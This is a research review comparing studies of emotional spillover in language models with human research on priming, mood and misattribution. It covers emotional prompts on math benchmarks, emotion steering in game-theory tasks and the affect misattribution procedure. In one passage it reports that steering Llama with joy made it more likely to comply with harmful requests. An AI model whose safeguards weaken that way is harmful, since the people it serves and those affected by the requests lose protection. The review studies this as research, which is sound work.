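Math problems have less in common with an emotional remark than the attitudes discussed above do. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* tested the effect of placing a short sentence such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before otherwise unchanged benchmark questions. Accuracy rarely changed much. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models scored between 93.9% and 95.0% without a remark, and none of six emotions changed any of their scores by more than half a percentage point. The largest change was a 1.8-point drop for OpenAI's GPT-OSS after an angry remark. Placing the remark in the middle of the question or after it made little difference.

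Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy on these problems to between 86.7% and 93.5%, depending on the model and the emotion. The models were therefore more sensitive to the question's wording than to the emotion that came with it.

Emotional remarks made the most difference on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. This fits the gradient, because emotional text has more to do with other people's feelings than with arithmetic. But the same emotion helped one model and hurt another. Priming could produce these mixed results if a remark makes some answer options more likely to be chosen and the right answer is only sometimes among them. A general state could also produce them, but only if it affects models differently.

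The researchers then trained a small program to choose the most useful emotion for each question, and it usually did better than the average fixed emotion. They conclude that the effect depends on how well the emotional framing fits the question. This fits poorly with the affective-state explanation, because if fear put a model in a general condition that affected its reasoning, it should change performance in broadly the same way across questions. An effect that depends on the match between a remark and a question looks more like an interaction between pieces of text.

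The flat results don't rule out an effect, for two reasons. First, the remarks were five to eight words long and expressed the user's feelings, so they were a much weaker induction than a page of the model's own writing. Second, accuracy can miss small shifts. The model always gave its most probable answer in these tests, so an emotional shift smaller than the right answer's lead over its closest rival would not change the score. A model could therefore have become slightly less confident on every question with no change in accuracy.

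### Emotion vectors in strategic games

Emotion has more room to affect choices that have no single right answer. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models of up to 4 billion parameters on problems from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They set the problems in episodes from the board game Diplomacy, matches from the video game StarCraft II, and invented workplace situations. They also rewrote the answer options to remove emotional wording, which blocks the simplest form of priming.

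They induced emotion by steering. Their vectors came from short descriptions of real events that readers had reliably associated with anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. For each decision, they compared the steered answer $y^{(e)}$ with the neutral answer $y^{(0)}$, as a fraction of the available range $R$:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|y^{(e)} - y^{(0)}|}{R}\right], \qquad \text{aligned drift} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\,(y^{(e)} - y^{(0)})}{R}\right]$$

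Here $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which way research on humans suggests the emotion should push the decision, and 0 where no direction is expected. Drift measures how much the decisions moved, and aligned drift measures how far they moved in the expected direction.

Without written reasoning, steering with emotion vectors shifted decisions by an average of 9% to 37% of the range, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues also steered with random vectors, and the shift was again between 9% and 37%. Most of the shift therefore came from disturbing a small model's activations, not from emotion.

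Aligned drift is the better measure of emotion, since random vectors produced almost none. Emotion vectors produced average aligned drift of up to about 7% of the range, and close to zero in all three Gemma models. The clearest effects were in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. In Zamba2-2.7B, the responder's aligned drift was about 33%. In the escalation game, where players keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already spent, aligned drift was around zero, and slightly negative in some models.

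Emotion vectors shift some decisions in a human-like direction, even when the options contain no emotional words. This is the best evidence so far that the effect reaches beyond vocabulary. The effect still partly follows the similarity between the emotion and the decision, because rejecting an unfair offer expresses anger in a way that raising a bid does not. The manipulation check was also weak for some emotions. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 models, the researchers steered one layer at a time and asked the model which emotional state it was in. "Fear" beat the other labels at no more than 7 of 88 layers at any steering strength.

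Emotional words can enter a model's reasoning even when the options contain none. Most models drifted more when they reasoned in writing before choosing. In Qwen3's thinking mode, longer reasoning came with more emotional words and larger shifts. A model can thus write its own associations between the emotion and a distant task, so that the two share more content than the researchers intended. This only partly explains the larger drift, because written reasoning usually made random vectors more disruptive too.

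### Word recall and word completion

Psychologists have other indirect tests of mood, which seem at first to avoid the problems of questionnaires. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) adapted two of them for PsySET, a collection of tests for models prompted, trained or steered towards an emotion or personality.

In the recall test, the model is given a long mixed list of words such as "kitten", "cheery", "burglar" and "malignant", and picks ten. The completion test uses fragments with more than one solution, such as "h_ll" ("hill" or "hell") and "_ope" ("hope" or "nope"). In human studies, people in a sad mood tend to remember sad words, and mood also affects how people complete fragments.

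The researchers scored each word with a published lexicon that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal and dominance. The score is the distance $\lVert w - c \rVert$ between the word's position $w$ on these three scales and the target emotion's position $c$. A lower score means the model chose words closer to the emotion.

These tests can't separate mood from priming. A model in a sad state should prefer words close to sadness, but so should a model that has only been primed, since priming means that the context has made related words more probable. The recall test also doesn't measure memory in a model, because the whole list is still in the prompt when the model chooses.

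If anything, the results lean towards priming. In Llama-3.1-8B, a plain instruction to express an emotion gave an average distance of 0.58 to 0.59, and adding examples of emotional text reduced it to about 0.50. Varying the requested intensity with words like "slightly" or "strongly" changed the tone of the model's writing but not the distance. The examples may have had an effect because they added emotional vocabulary to the context, but they also show the model what kind of character to play, so priming isn't the only possible explanation.

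The distance score mixes two possible effects, and the tests would be more useful if they scored them separately. After a story about a bereavement, priming should favor "death" and "mausoleum", while a generally negative state should favor unpleasant words on the same list that are unrelated to the induced emotion, such as "psoriasis".

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested steered models on tasks much less related to the emotion. Joy made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests, and anger made it more toxic but slightly better at protecting private information. Both emotions made it worse at correcting false claims in questions. These effects are broad, as they would have to be if the emotion acted as an affective state, but opposite emotions sometimes had the same effect, and the results partly depended on whether the researchers used prompts or vectors. The random-vector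 results from the strategic games suggest that some of these effects may occur because a disturbed model does many things slightly worse. The researchers suggest that anger may protect private information because it makes the model give shorter answers and refuse more readily.

### What the gradient can establish

Overall, reading or writing emotional material has large effects on how models answer questions about the same emotion, smaller effects on questions about related feelings, and weak or inconsistent effects on distant tasks. Priming predicts this pattern. A strong general state would have affected everything the models did next, so its effects on distant tasks should have been easier to find.

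The evidence against a weak affective state is much less decisive. Responses to the tariff items were close to the maximum, and a small shift could not change most answers to the benchmark questions. Trauma stories had an effect in the grocery-shopping study, but it had no neutral story for comparison, and the tariff items show how much an unrelated piece of neutral writing can change responses.

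The similarity scale is also a matter of judgment, since none of these studies measured how closely its tasks were related in meaning to the induction. Concern for people in hardship may be closer in meaning to gratitude for someone's help than the label "distal" implies, and a model may connect topics that seem unrelated to the researchers.

People's distal effects were small too. Remembering a moment of gratitude clearly made people feel more grateful, but it changed their concern about tariffs by −0.01 points. Few would take this as evidence that people don't have moods, since moods don't affect every attitude. The Llama twins' equally small shift on the same items therefore doesn't show that they lack an affective state.

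## Which kinds of priming have survived replication in people?

Psychologists use "priming" for two claims. Semantic priming means that people process a word more easily after meeting a related one. Behavioral priming means that an idea activated in passing changes what people then do, such as how fast they walk. The evidence for semantic priming is very strong, while many of the best-known findings on behavioral priming have failed to replicate. Spillover in language models is also a change in behavior, so these failures may count against priming as an explanation for it, depending on which step of the human process failed.

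### Word recognition

The usual test of semantic priming is the lexical decision task. Participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. They tend to recognize "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after "cat". Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, give the standard explanation, spreading activation. On this theory, memory is a network in which related concepts have stronger links. Reading "nurse" activates its concept, and some of the activation spreads to "doctor", so people need less stimulation from the screen to recognize that word.

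Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, ran the largest test so far, with 25,163 participants in 19 languages. Each session had about 800 letter strings, half of them nonwords. A target word followed a related word for some participants and an unrelated word for others. The researchers converted each response time to a $z$-score, which expresses it in standard deviations from that participant's own average, so that generally slow people would not distort the results. The priming effect for a target word $i$ was then

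$$\text{priming}_i = \bar{z}_{i,\,\text{unrelated}} - \bar{z}_{i,\,\text{related}}$$

The average priming effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 31 milliseconds. It appeared in every language, with averages between 0.09 and 0.15 standard deviations. The earlier Semantic Priming Project, which used 1,661 English target words, found an effect of 23 to 25 milliseconds. In the multi-language study, fewer than a fifth of the word pairs were related, so participants had little reason to guess the next word, although the design can't fully separate automatic activation from deliberate expectation.

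The average priming effect is much more dependable than the measurements for single words or people. Buchanan and colleagues split the trials randomly in half, calculated the priming effects in each half and correlated them. The reliability was 0.56 for words and only 0.08 for participants, where 1 would be perfect. A person who showed strong priming in one half of the trials was hardly more likely than anyone else to show it in the other. Some pairs, such as "rescue" and "save", had strong effects in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.80 for words would take about 557 participants per word in each condition.

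This calls for caution in experiments on language models, which often use only a few emotional texts and one or two later tasks. Even if priming occurs on average, a particular story and task could show a large effect, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction.

### Walking speed

The most famous claim about behavioral priming comes from an experiment that Bargh, Chen and Burrows published in 1996. Participants rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and some were given words related to old age. Those participants then walked more slowly down the hallway as they left, and only one of 19 seemed aware that the words might have influenced them. The explanation was that the words activated the stereotype of old people, which includes slowness, and that this slowed the participants' walking.

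Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, point out two weaknesses in the original method. An assistant had timed the walk with a stopwatch, and the experimenter who handed out the word task could have known which participants had the old-age version. They repeated the experiment with 120 students, twice the original number. Hidden infrared sensors timed the walk, and the word task came in a sealed envelope so that the experimenter didn't know which version each student had. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the original effect.

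In a second experiment, with 50 new participants, Doyen and colleagues let the experimenters see who had the old-age words. They told half of the experimenters to expect these participants to walk more slowly and the other half to expect faster walking. The experimenters timed the walks with a stopwatch while the sensors ran in the background.

| What the experimenter expected of participants with old-age words | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
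|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The original effect replicated only when the experimenter expected it. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded it on their stopwatches, but the sensors showed no such difference. The experimenter's expectation also affected walking time more than the words did. According to the sensors, participants given either set of words took 6.75 seconds on average if their experimenter expected slowing, and 6.04 seconds if not.

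Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words and the experimenter's behavior work together, because experimenters' expectations alone didn't make participants who were given old-age words walk faster than the others. Each group had only about a dozen people, so this is weak evidence that the words contributed anything. A language model can't pick up on an experimenter's manner, but a prompt that asks it to act afraid reveals the expected result at least as plainly.

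### Hostile sentences

The hostility studies are closer to research on language models because they measure a judgment rather than a movement. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had people make sentences out of scrambled words such as "hand break his nose". For some participants, 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others 20% did. Everyone then read about a man called Donald, who did things like insisting that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. The group with more hostile sentences rated Donald about three points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10 than the other group did. The difference was also about three points for a list of ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson in. Psychologists call this shift in judgment towards the earlier material "assimilation".

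The original study had 96 participants in 24 conditions, with only four in each. Wyer later said the article may have contained a statistical error. He also supplied materials and vetted the protocol for a replication by McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*. Their main analysis covered 5,610 participants in 22 laboratories. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated the man 0.08 points more hostile (95% interval 0.004 to 0.16) and the ambiguous acts 0.08 points less hostile (−0.18 to 0.01).

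The first result is barely statistically significant, with a Cohen's d of roughly 0.06. McCarthy and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,362 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

For the replication, the researchers had to write new sentences, and they renamed the man Ronald so that nobody would think of Donald Trump. Participants also did both tasks in one long booklet, whereas the original presented them as separate studies. Wyer had warned that this difference might matter, but he and Srull had found the effect in 1980 with a long packet of unrelated tasks. *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect*, by McCarthy, Gervais and others, tried to address the limitations with a close replication of 2,123 people and a looser one of 2,579, across 29 laboratories. Neither detected the effect, and the researchers advise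 against spending more resources on methods of this kind.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Supporters of behavioral priming can point to meta-analyses. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal. They found an average effect size (d) of about 0.33 to 0.35 and judged that publication bias had affected it only minimally. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, extended the analysis to 351 studies and concluded that the effect "remains robust when using the most advanced bias detection methods".

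Publication bias could nevertheless produce an average like this from nothing. The original studies that Mac Giolla and colleagues examined had an average of 63 participants. With two groups of about 31, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if

$$|d| > t_{\text{crit}} \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx 2.0 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{31}} \approx 0.5$$

where $n$ is the size of each group. If journals accept only significant results, studies of this size have to report effects of at least 0.5, even when the true effect is zero. The effects in those original studies averaged 0.72. Statistical corrections try to work out what is missing from the published results, but Mac Giolla and colleagues note that no correction is perfect. How well one works depends on facts that nobody knows, such as how often researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that succeeded.

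They therefore pooled only close replications, which follow the original method as exactly as possible. They found 70, which tested 49 findings about social priming, a broader term that includes effects on judgments and attitudes as well as behavior.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
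| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If none of the effects were real, we would expect about one of the 52 independent attempts to produce a significant result in the original direction by chance. The average effect across these attempts has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.03, which excludes a moderate effect that the individual studies were too small to detect.

Defenders reply that priming is subtle and depends on context, so a failed replication may have changed some condition that the effect needs. Others suggest that the independent teams lacked the original researchers' skill. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and that a hidden condition would need to have spoiled all 52 attempts. Unless defenders specify in advance when an effect should appear, no result could count against it. *Priming* (2026), a post on the blog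 Replication Index, argues that the evidence gathered by Dai and colleagues doesn't support their own conclusion, and challenges defenders to demonstrate the effect in the lab. An earlier post, *Priming MAY Work* (2026), objects that nobody has retracted the old studies, so new meta-analyses still include them.

The critics have the better case, but their evidence has gaps. Researchers don't choose findings to replicate at random, and they may prefer the ones they already doubt. Mac Giolla and colleagues also left out experiments in which each person responds after several different primes, because the published reports rarely gave the statistics needed. McCarthy and colleagues think such experiments are a more promising way to find effects on judgment, if the delay between prime and response is brief. So the replications are strong evidence against large effects from a single subtle exposure,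 but much weaker evidence against small effects that appear over many quick trials.

### From concept to output in a language model

In people, the finding that a word activates related concepts replicates, but it is doubtful that an active concept then changes behavior. Someone who recognizes "doctor" 31 milliseconds sooner won't necessarily say "doctor", let alone walk or judge differently.

That second step is much shorter in a language model because its behavior consists of text. The activations that represent a concept also feed into the probabilities of the next token, so activating the concept can change the output directly, as steering with the "sad" vector did. Behavioral priming's poor replication record in people therefore doesn't rule out a priming explanation of spillover in models. If active concepts rarely change what people do, a change in someone's behavior after a sad film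 is more likely to come from their mood, but we can't make the same inference about a model.

In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) measured structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure, in text written by language models. English speakers can say "The woman gave the man the book" or "The woman gave the book to the man". They showed a model a sentence with one of these structures, then an unfinished one such as "The student sent the", and checked which structure the model used to complete it. They tested seven base models (trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants) with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

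All seven produced more sentences with a given structure after an example of it than after an unrelated structure or no sentence at all. This held for both structures, even when the two sentences shared no words and had little meaning in common. An automatic classifier labeled the structures and agreed with human judgments on 86% to 90% of the sentences checked, so the exact rates are uncertain. But its mistakes could have created the effect only if they depended on the preceding sentence.

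The "to the man" structure, which the models already used more often, increased by more percentage points, but the rarer structure increased more relative to its baseline. Pucci and colleagues connect this to the finding that people show stronger priming for less common structures. It could also follow from how probabilities work. If priming added 0.5 to the log-odds of either structure, one with a probability of 20% would rise to about 29%, a gain of 9 percentage points, or 46% of its baseline. One with a probability of 5% would rise to about 8%, a gain of 3 points, or 60% of its baseline. For the same reason, comparing emotional spillover between tasks by raw percentages can be misleading, and a margin in log-probabilities is usually a better measure.

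Priming was stronger when the unfinished sentence continued the scene. After a sentence about giving a toy to a man, the models reused its structure more often when the next sentence began "The man sent the" than when it began "The student sent the". The boost was clear in all seven models for the rarer structure and in six for the more common one. This suggests that an emotional story should influence a task more if the task seems to continue it, which fits the gradient from related to distant tasks. But the sentence that continues the scene also repeats "man", and Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that repetition alone may explain some of the boost.

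Completions that reused the first sentence's structure were also closer to it in wording and meaning. In Phi-2, for example, their average similarity in meaning to an unrelated first sentence was 0.36, compared with 0.26 for other completions. The different kinds of priming seem to occur together, though Pucci and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other. Some of the overlap may be built into the comparison, since two sentences with the same structure often share small words such as "to". Pucci and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that meaning overlap and word repetition affect models more than they affect people.

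Structural priming makes it harder to design a control for emotional spillover. A frightening story differs from a neutral one in form as well as vocabulary. It may, for instance, use the first person, short statements and hesitant phrasing. Removing the emotional words from the later task wouldn't stop the model from reusing these forms. A good neutral text would match the story's form as well as its length, unlike the encyclopedic paragraphs in the first anxiety study.

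The results don't show that priming can change every kind of decision. Going from reading a sentence structure to reusing it is a much smaller step than going from reading a text to turning down a gamble with favorable odds. Pucci and colleagues also tested only one pair of structures, only in English, and didn't test any models trained as assistants.

Priming is much easier to measure in models than in people. A researcher can give the same model a task with and without the emotional text, and the first attempt doesn't affect the second. The researcher can often read the probability of each answer directly, too. Finding an effect as small as the one in the hostility replication would therefore not require thousands of volunteers. But running one prompt thousands of times only measures that prompt more precisely. To learn about emotional text in general, researchers need many different stories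 and tasks, as Buchanan and colleagues needed many words.

Because samples from language models cost little, researchers can also easily try dozens of prompts and publish only the one that works. This can fill the literature with effects that nobody else can reproduce. Registering the prompts and analysis in advance would help, as would independent replication.

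## How do psychologists separate an active emotion concept from an emotional state?

A sad film gives a viewer the idea of sadness and, usually, some sadness as well. If the viewer then judges a stranger harshly, either the idea or the feeling could be responsible. Psychologists have argued about this since the early 1980s, and one influential theory holds that the two differ little, because a mood affects judgment by priming.

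### Mood as an active node

Bower proposed in 1981, in *Mood and memory*, that each emotion has its own node in the memory network. A person's sadness node is linked to events that happened while they were sad and to ideas that go with sadness. When something makes them sad, the node becomes active and activation spreads along its links, so sad memories and themes come to mind more easily. Bower found that sad readers attended more to the sad material in a story, identified with its sad character, and remembered more about that character. The theory also predicts that mood affects free association and how people categorize what they see.

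In the network version of this idea, described in Mayer and Gayle's *Toward better specification of the mood-congruency effect in memory*, a mood activates concepts of similar valence, which then activate others. New material that matches the mood is easier to learn because it has more associations to connect with.

If Bower is right, an affective state would also produce the gradient found in language models, where effects fade as the later task becomes less related to the induction. Activation weakens as it spreads, so a sad mood should influence thoughts of loss more than opinions on trade policy. Finding no effect on distant tasks would then be evidence against a state that changes all processing directly, but not against a mood that works as Bower describes.

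The theory predicts that a sad person will recognize the word "grief" unusually fast, because it is closely linked to the active node for sadness. But Havas, Glenberg and Rinck (2007) describe the interactions between mood and lexical decisions as "limited". The evidence that moods bring matching memories to mind is also mixed.

### Feelings as evidence

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed the main alternative, affect-as-information. On this theory, people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it and treating their current feeling as the answer. In a 1983 study, Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on the first warm days of spring or on cold, rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The weather influenced people's moods, which they drew on when they answered.

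A respondent in this survey can rate their life more highly on a sunny day without remembering more happy events, because they take the good feeling itself as evidence that life is going well. People tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to, so they can easily attribute it to the wrong thing. Psychologists call this misattribution.

Bower's theory therefore predicts that a mood affects a judgment only if a chain of associations connects them. Affect-as-information predicts that a mood can influence any judgment for which a feeling seems relevant, even one with no related content, but that it should lose its influence if the person realizes that it has another cause. Experiments test this loss of influence by pointing out the mood's true source to participants.

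In practice, an active emotion concept is hard to tell apart from an emotional state. Clore and Colcombe (2003), in *The parallel worlds of affective concepts and feelings*, argue that the two run in parallel and can mimic each other. Someone may see an ambiguous remark as kind because they have the idea of kindness in mind or because they are in a good mood. If a judgment shifts towards the emotional material, we can't tell from the shift alone which of the two caused it.

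### Activating the concept without the feeling

Åse Innes-Ker and Paula Niedenthal tried to separate the two in *Emotion Concepts and Emotional States in Social Judgment and Categorization* (2002). Some participants unscrambled emotional sentences, a task meant to activate emotion concepts without arousing emotion. Others went through an emotion induction. As a check, participants reported their own feelings, which the sentence task left largely unchanged. The induced emotions shifted social judgments and categorization, but the activated concepts did not have the same effect.

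This result is hard to explain if a mood is only an active concept, because the sentence task should then have produced at least a weaker version of the same shift. Together with the weak effect of mood on word recognition, the result suggests that feelings influence judgments by some route other than making related words more accessible.

But the concept prime may have been too weak. In the large replications, unscrambling hostile sentences barely changed judgments of hostility, even though the sentences and the judgments concerned the same trait. We would therefore now expect a sentence task to fail to shift a judgment, whatever role feelings play. For a fair comparison, a researcher would need to show that the prime activated the concept about as strongly as the induction did.

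Relying on self-report is also a weakness, since people may not notice or mention a faint feeling, and brief pleasant or unpleasant words can sometimes alter mood. Other measures are not obviously better. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023) used software to score facial expressions and detected no effect of the inductions on how positive or negative participants' faces looked. The paper concludes that self-reports are the best check.

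Some psychologists also doubt that people can use an emotion concept without feeling any of the emotion. *Emotional conception* (Halberstadt, Winkielman and colleagues, 2009) presents an embodied account in which using a concept partly recreates the experiences it came from, so thinking about anger would involve partly simulating being angry. If this is right, a concept prime induces a weak form of the emotional state, and the experiment compares a weaker state with a stronger one.

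An active emotion concept and an emotional state can also interact. In one experiment, an unpleasant state made the world seem threatening only to people who had first been primed with the concept of fear. Such an effect depends on both the concept and the feeling, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

### The Affect Misattribution Procedure

Another line of research uses very small doses of emotion and many quick judgments. Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005), in *An inkblot for attitudes*, introduced the Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) as a way to measure attitudes without asking about them. Gawronski and Ye, in *What Drives Priming Effects in the Affect Misattribution Procedure?*, used a typical version. Each trial went as follows:

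1. A cross appeared on the screen for 500 milliseconds.
2. A pleasant or unpleasant photograph, the prime, replaced it for 75 milliseconds.
3. The screen went blank for 125 milliseconds.
4. A Chinese character appeared for 100 milliseconds. Participants in such experiments can't read Chinese, so it has no meaning for them.
5. A black-and-white pattern covered the character, and the participant judged whether it was more or less pleasant to look at than the average Chinese character.

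The participants did this 100 times. Gawronski and Ye warned them beforehand that the photographs could bias their answers and told them to try hard not to let this happen. The size of the effect is

$$\text{AMP effect} = P(\text{pleasant} \mid \text{pleasant prime}) - P(\text{pleasant} \mid \text{unpleasant prime})$$

The effect is usually large. Payne and colleagues reported an average Cohen's d of 1.25, and the warnings did not reduce it. They explained the effect as affect-as-information operating over milliseconds. The photograph causes a slight feeling, and because participants are looking at the character when they have to answer, they take the feeling to be a reaction to the character.

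An active concept could have the same effect, however. In a 2009 experiment by Deutsch and Gawronski, participants saw words for living or lifeless things and guessed whether each character stood for something living. They guessed "living" more often after words for living things. Being alive is not a feeling, so an active concept must be enough to shift this kind of guess.

### Feeling or meaning

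In most AMPs, the two explanations predict the same answer. For example, a picture of puppies means something pleasant and also feels pleasant. Blaison, Imhoff and colleagues (2012), in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure*, used angry faces as primes because an angry face means anger but may make the viewer feel afraid. They asked participants whether each Chinese character evoked anger or fear. Angry faces should lead to more "anger" answers if their meaning carries over, and to more "fear" answers if the viewer's feeling does.

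They tested this with 150 German students and again with 86 French students. The table gives the percentage of "anger" answers.

| Prime | German students | French students |
|---|---|---|
| Angry face | 63% | 58% |
| Gray square | 58% | 53% |
| Fearful face | 49% | 43% |

In both groups, answers followed the emotion the faces showed. Angry faces should frighten socially anxious people more, so Blaison and colleagues checked whether the more anxious German students gave fewer "anger" answers after seeing angry faces, and found that they did not.

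Half of the French students had first watched frightening scenes from *The Silence of the Lambs* and *The Shining*, while the control group watched people sitting in a public garden. Afterwards, the frightened group rated their fear during the film at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 1.9 for the control group. The fright made no difference to the AMP results. Compared with the gray square, angry faces raised "anger" answers by 6 percentage points in the frightened group and 5 in the control group.

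The frightened group didn't give more "fear" answers overall, either. This is close to a spillover experiment in people. It had a strong induction, a successful manipulation check and an unrelated later judgment, but the emotion did not carry over. The cause of the students' fear was obvious, though, and affect-as-information predicts that such a feeling will have little influence.

In the last study, Blaison and colleagues gave women mild electric shocks after two of four angry faces to make those two frightening. They measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, during the AMP. They analyzed only the 34 women whose skin responded more strongly to the faces paired with shocks, and these women also reported more fear of those faces. This time the women chose between "flight" and "aggression", and they answered "aggression" 51% of the time after a gray square and 59% after an angry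 face. The difference between angry faces paired with shocks and those without was 4 points and not significant.

This study shows that people can be measurably afraid and still follow the meaning of a picture. But judging from the reported test statistic, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is nearly as wide as the whole effect of meaning. The study could easily have missed a small contribution from fear.

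Gawronski and Ye object that the angry faces may not have separated meaning from feeling. People automatically mimic faces they see, and mimicking an angry face may make them feel slightly angry. That feeling would match the face's meaning, so misattributing it would lead to the same "anger" answers. Skin conductance can't rule this out, because anger is also arousing.

In one of their own experiments, the primes produced feelings but participants didn't know what the primes meant, and the AMP effect still appeared. In another, the key that meant "pleasant" changed randomly on every trial, so a photograph could not prepare participants to press a particular key. The effect was about as strong as with fixed keys. The researchers conclude that people misattribute whatever the prime brings up, whether a feeling or a concept.

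Other evidence suggests that feelings play some role. *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing*, a review, describes studies in which emotional words and faces, shown too briefly to notice, changed how funny participants found cartoons. This happened only when participants could move their smiling muscles, which the researchers prevented in some cases by having them hold a pen between their lips. Von Gunten (2016), in *Using ERPs to investigate valence processing in the affect misattribution procedure*, recorded electrical brain activity during the AMP. The recordings reflected the content of the photographs and its influence on how participants processed the characters, but the strength of these responses didn't correlate with how much the photographs affected participants' answers.

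Gawronski and Ye's conclusion fits these results best. Meaning alone can produce the AMP effect, as the guesses about living things show, and feeling alone probably can too. So we can't tell from an ordinary AMP score which of them produced it, even though the procedure is named for affect.

### Whether people notice the influence

People can misattribute a feeling only if they don't recognize where it came from. Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023), in *Effects on the Affect Misattribution Procedure are strongly moderated by influence awareness*, asked participants whether the prime had influenced their answers. The prime's effect was much larger when they said it had.

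In *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults*, a small study of 27 people, primes lasting 75 milliseconds had almost no effect except on trials where participants reported an influence. On those trials, participants judged the character pleasant 92% of the time after a positive prime and 4.5% after a negative one. On the other trials, the figures were 79% and 77%.

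Payne and others reported in 2013 that the effect was just as large when participants could skip trials on which they felt influenced. *Intention Invention and the Affect Misattribution Procedure*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a study by Hughes and colleagues as a failed replication. They found that the effect was significantly larger in the standard version than in the version with skipping.

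These results suggest that many participants answer according to the photograph. *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* tests a related idea, that people turn the task into a yes-or-no question ("Is it pleasant?") and answer it based on the prime. In three preregistered experiments, small changes to the response options canceled or reversed the effect. If the effect came from misattributed feelings, it should not depend so much on how the options are worded.

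A reasonable reply is that people's reports of being influenced may result from the AMP effect, and so be weak evidence of how it arose. Someone who has just called a character pleasant after seeing a puppy may infer that the puppy influenced them, because the two match. People report the same pattern when they judge whether a picture influenced somebody else, whose reactions they can't observe.

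Making people try harder weakens priming but doesn't eliminate it. Eder and Deutsch (2015), in *Watch the target!*, found this when they told participants that a real word appeared on every trial and gave them feedback on supposed mistakes. In *A Double Dissociation between Conscious and Non-conscious Priming of Responses and Affect*, feelings carried over to neutral symbols only from images that participants had not consciously seen. People may therefore truly misattribute their feelings when they miss the source entirely, but respond more deliberately in the ordinary affect misattribution procedure (AMP), where the photographs are easy to see.

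### A concept-only control for language models

The most useful idea here for research on language models is the concept-only control, a text that activates the same emotion concepts as the induction but describes nothing that would frighten, sadden or cheer a reader. If the induction is a first-person account of being trapped in a burning building, the control could be dictionary entries for "fear", "danger" and "escape", or unrelated sentences that use these words in passing. The anxiety and digital-twin studies had no such control.

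With a neutral text as well, an experimenter can divide the spillover into two parts. If $m$ is the log-probability margin between two answers on the later task, then

$$m_{\text{induction}} - m_{\text{neutral}} = (m_{\text{concept}} - m_{\text{neutral}}) + (m_{\text{induction}} - m_{\text{concept}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the emotion concepts alone, and the second is what the emotional account adds. If the second is close to zero, we don't need to suppose that the model was in an affective state. If it is large, something other than the concepts matters, but that could be the plot, the first-person voice or a frightened narrator whose character the model continues, rather than an affective state.

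The control also has to activate the concepts strongly enough, or it will have the same weakness as the sentence task in people. This is easier to check in a model, because an experimenter can measure the probabilities of fear-related words or the activity along an emotion vector just before the later task begins, then revise the control until its measurement matches the induction's.

Researchers have no comparable way to check that the control does not induce an emotional state in a model. Innes-Ker and Niedenthal could ask people how they felt, and Blaison and colleagues could measure arousal through the skin. These checks are imperfect, but they do not depend only on the meaning of the material. A model has no body to measure, and its self-reports may only reflect the text. An emotion vector does not provide the missing check, because it can become active when a model merely reads about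 an emotion. Psychologists can also frighten people with shocks or cheer them with music, whereas an induction for a text-only model normally consists of words, which also activate the concepts they express. Steering avoids the words but also primes concepts, as it did with the "sad" vector.

Blaison and colleagues' design avoids part of this problem because it needs no measure of feeling. To adapt it, researchers could give a model an angry, threatening message addressed to it, then have it choose between a gamble and a sure sum. Going by Tak and colleagues' results for anger and fear prompts, the message's angry vocabulary would make the gamble more likely, while a recipient's fear would make the sure sum more likely. But understanding the message includes recognizing that its recipient is likely to be afraid, which also activates the concept of fear. A cautious choice would therefore still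 not prove that the model was in a fearful state.

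## In people, does the effect disappear once its source is pointed out?

If affect-as-information is right, a mood should lose its influence once people learn that it has an irrelevant cause, an effect psychologists call discounting. Schwarz and Clore tested for it in two experiments in their 1983 paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They reasoned that pointing out the source of a mood should weaken the influence of a feeling but not that of active memories and ideas.

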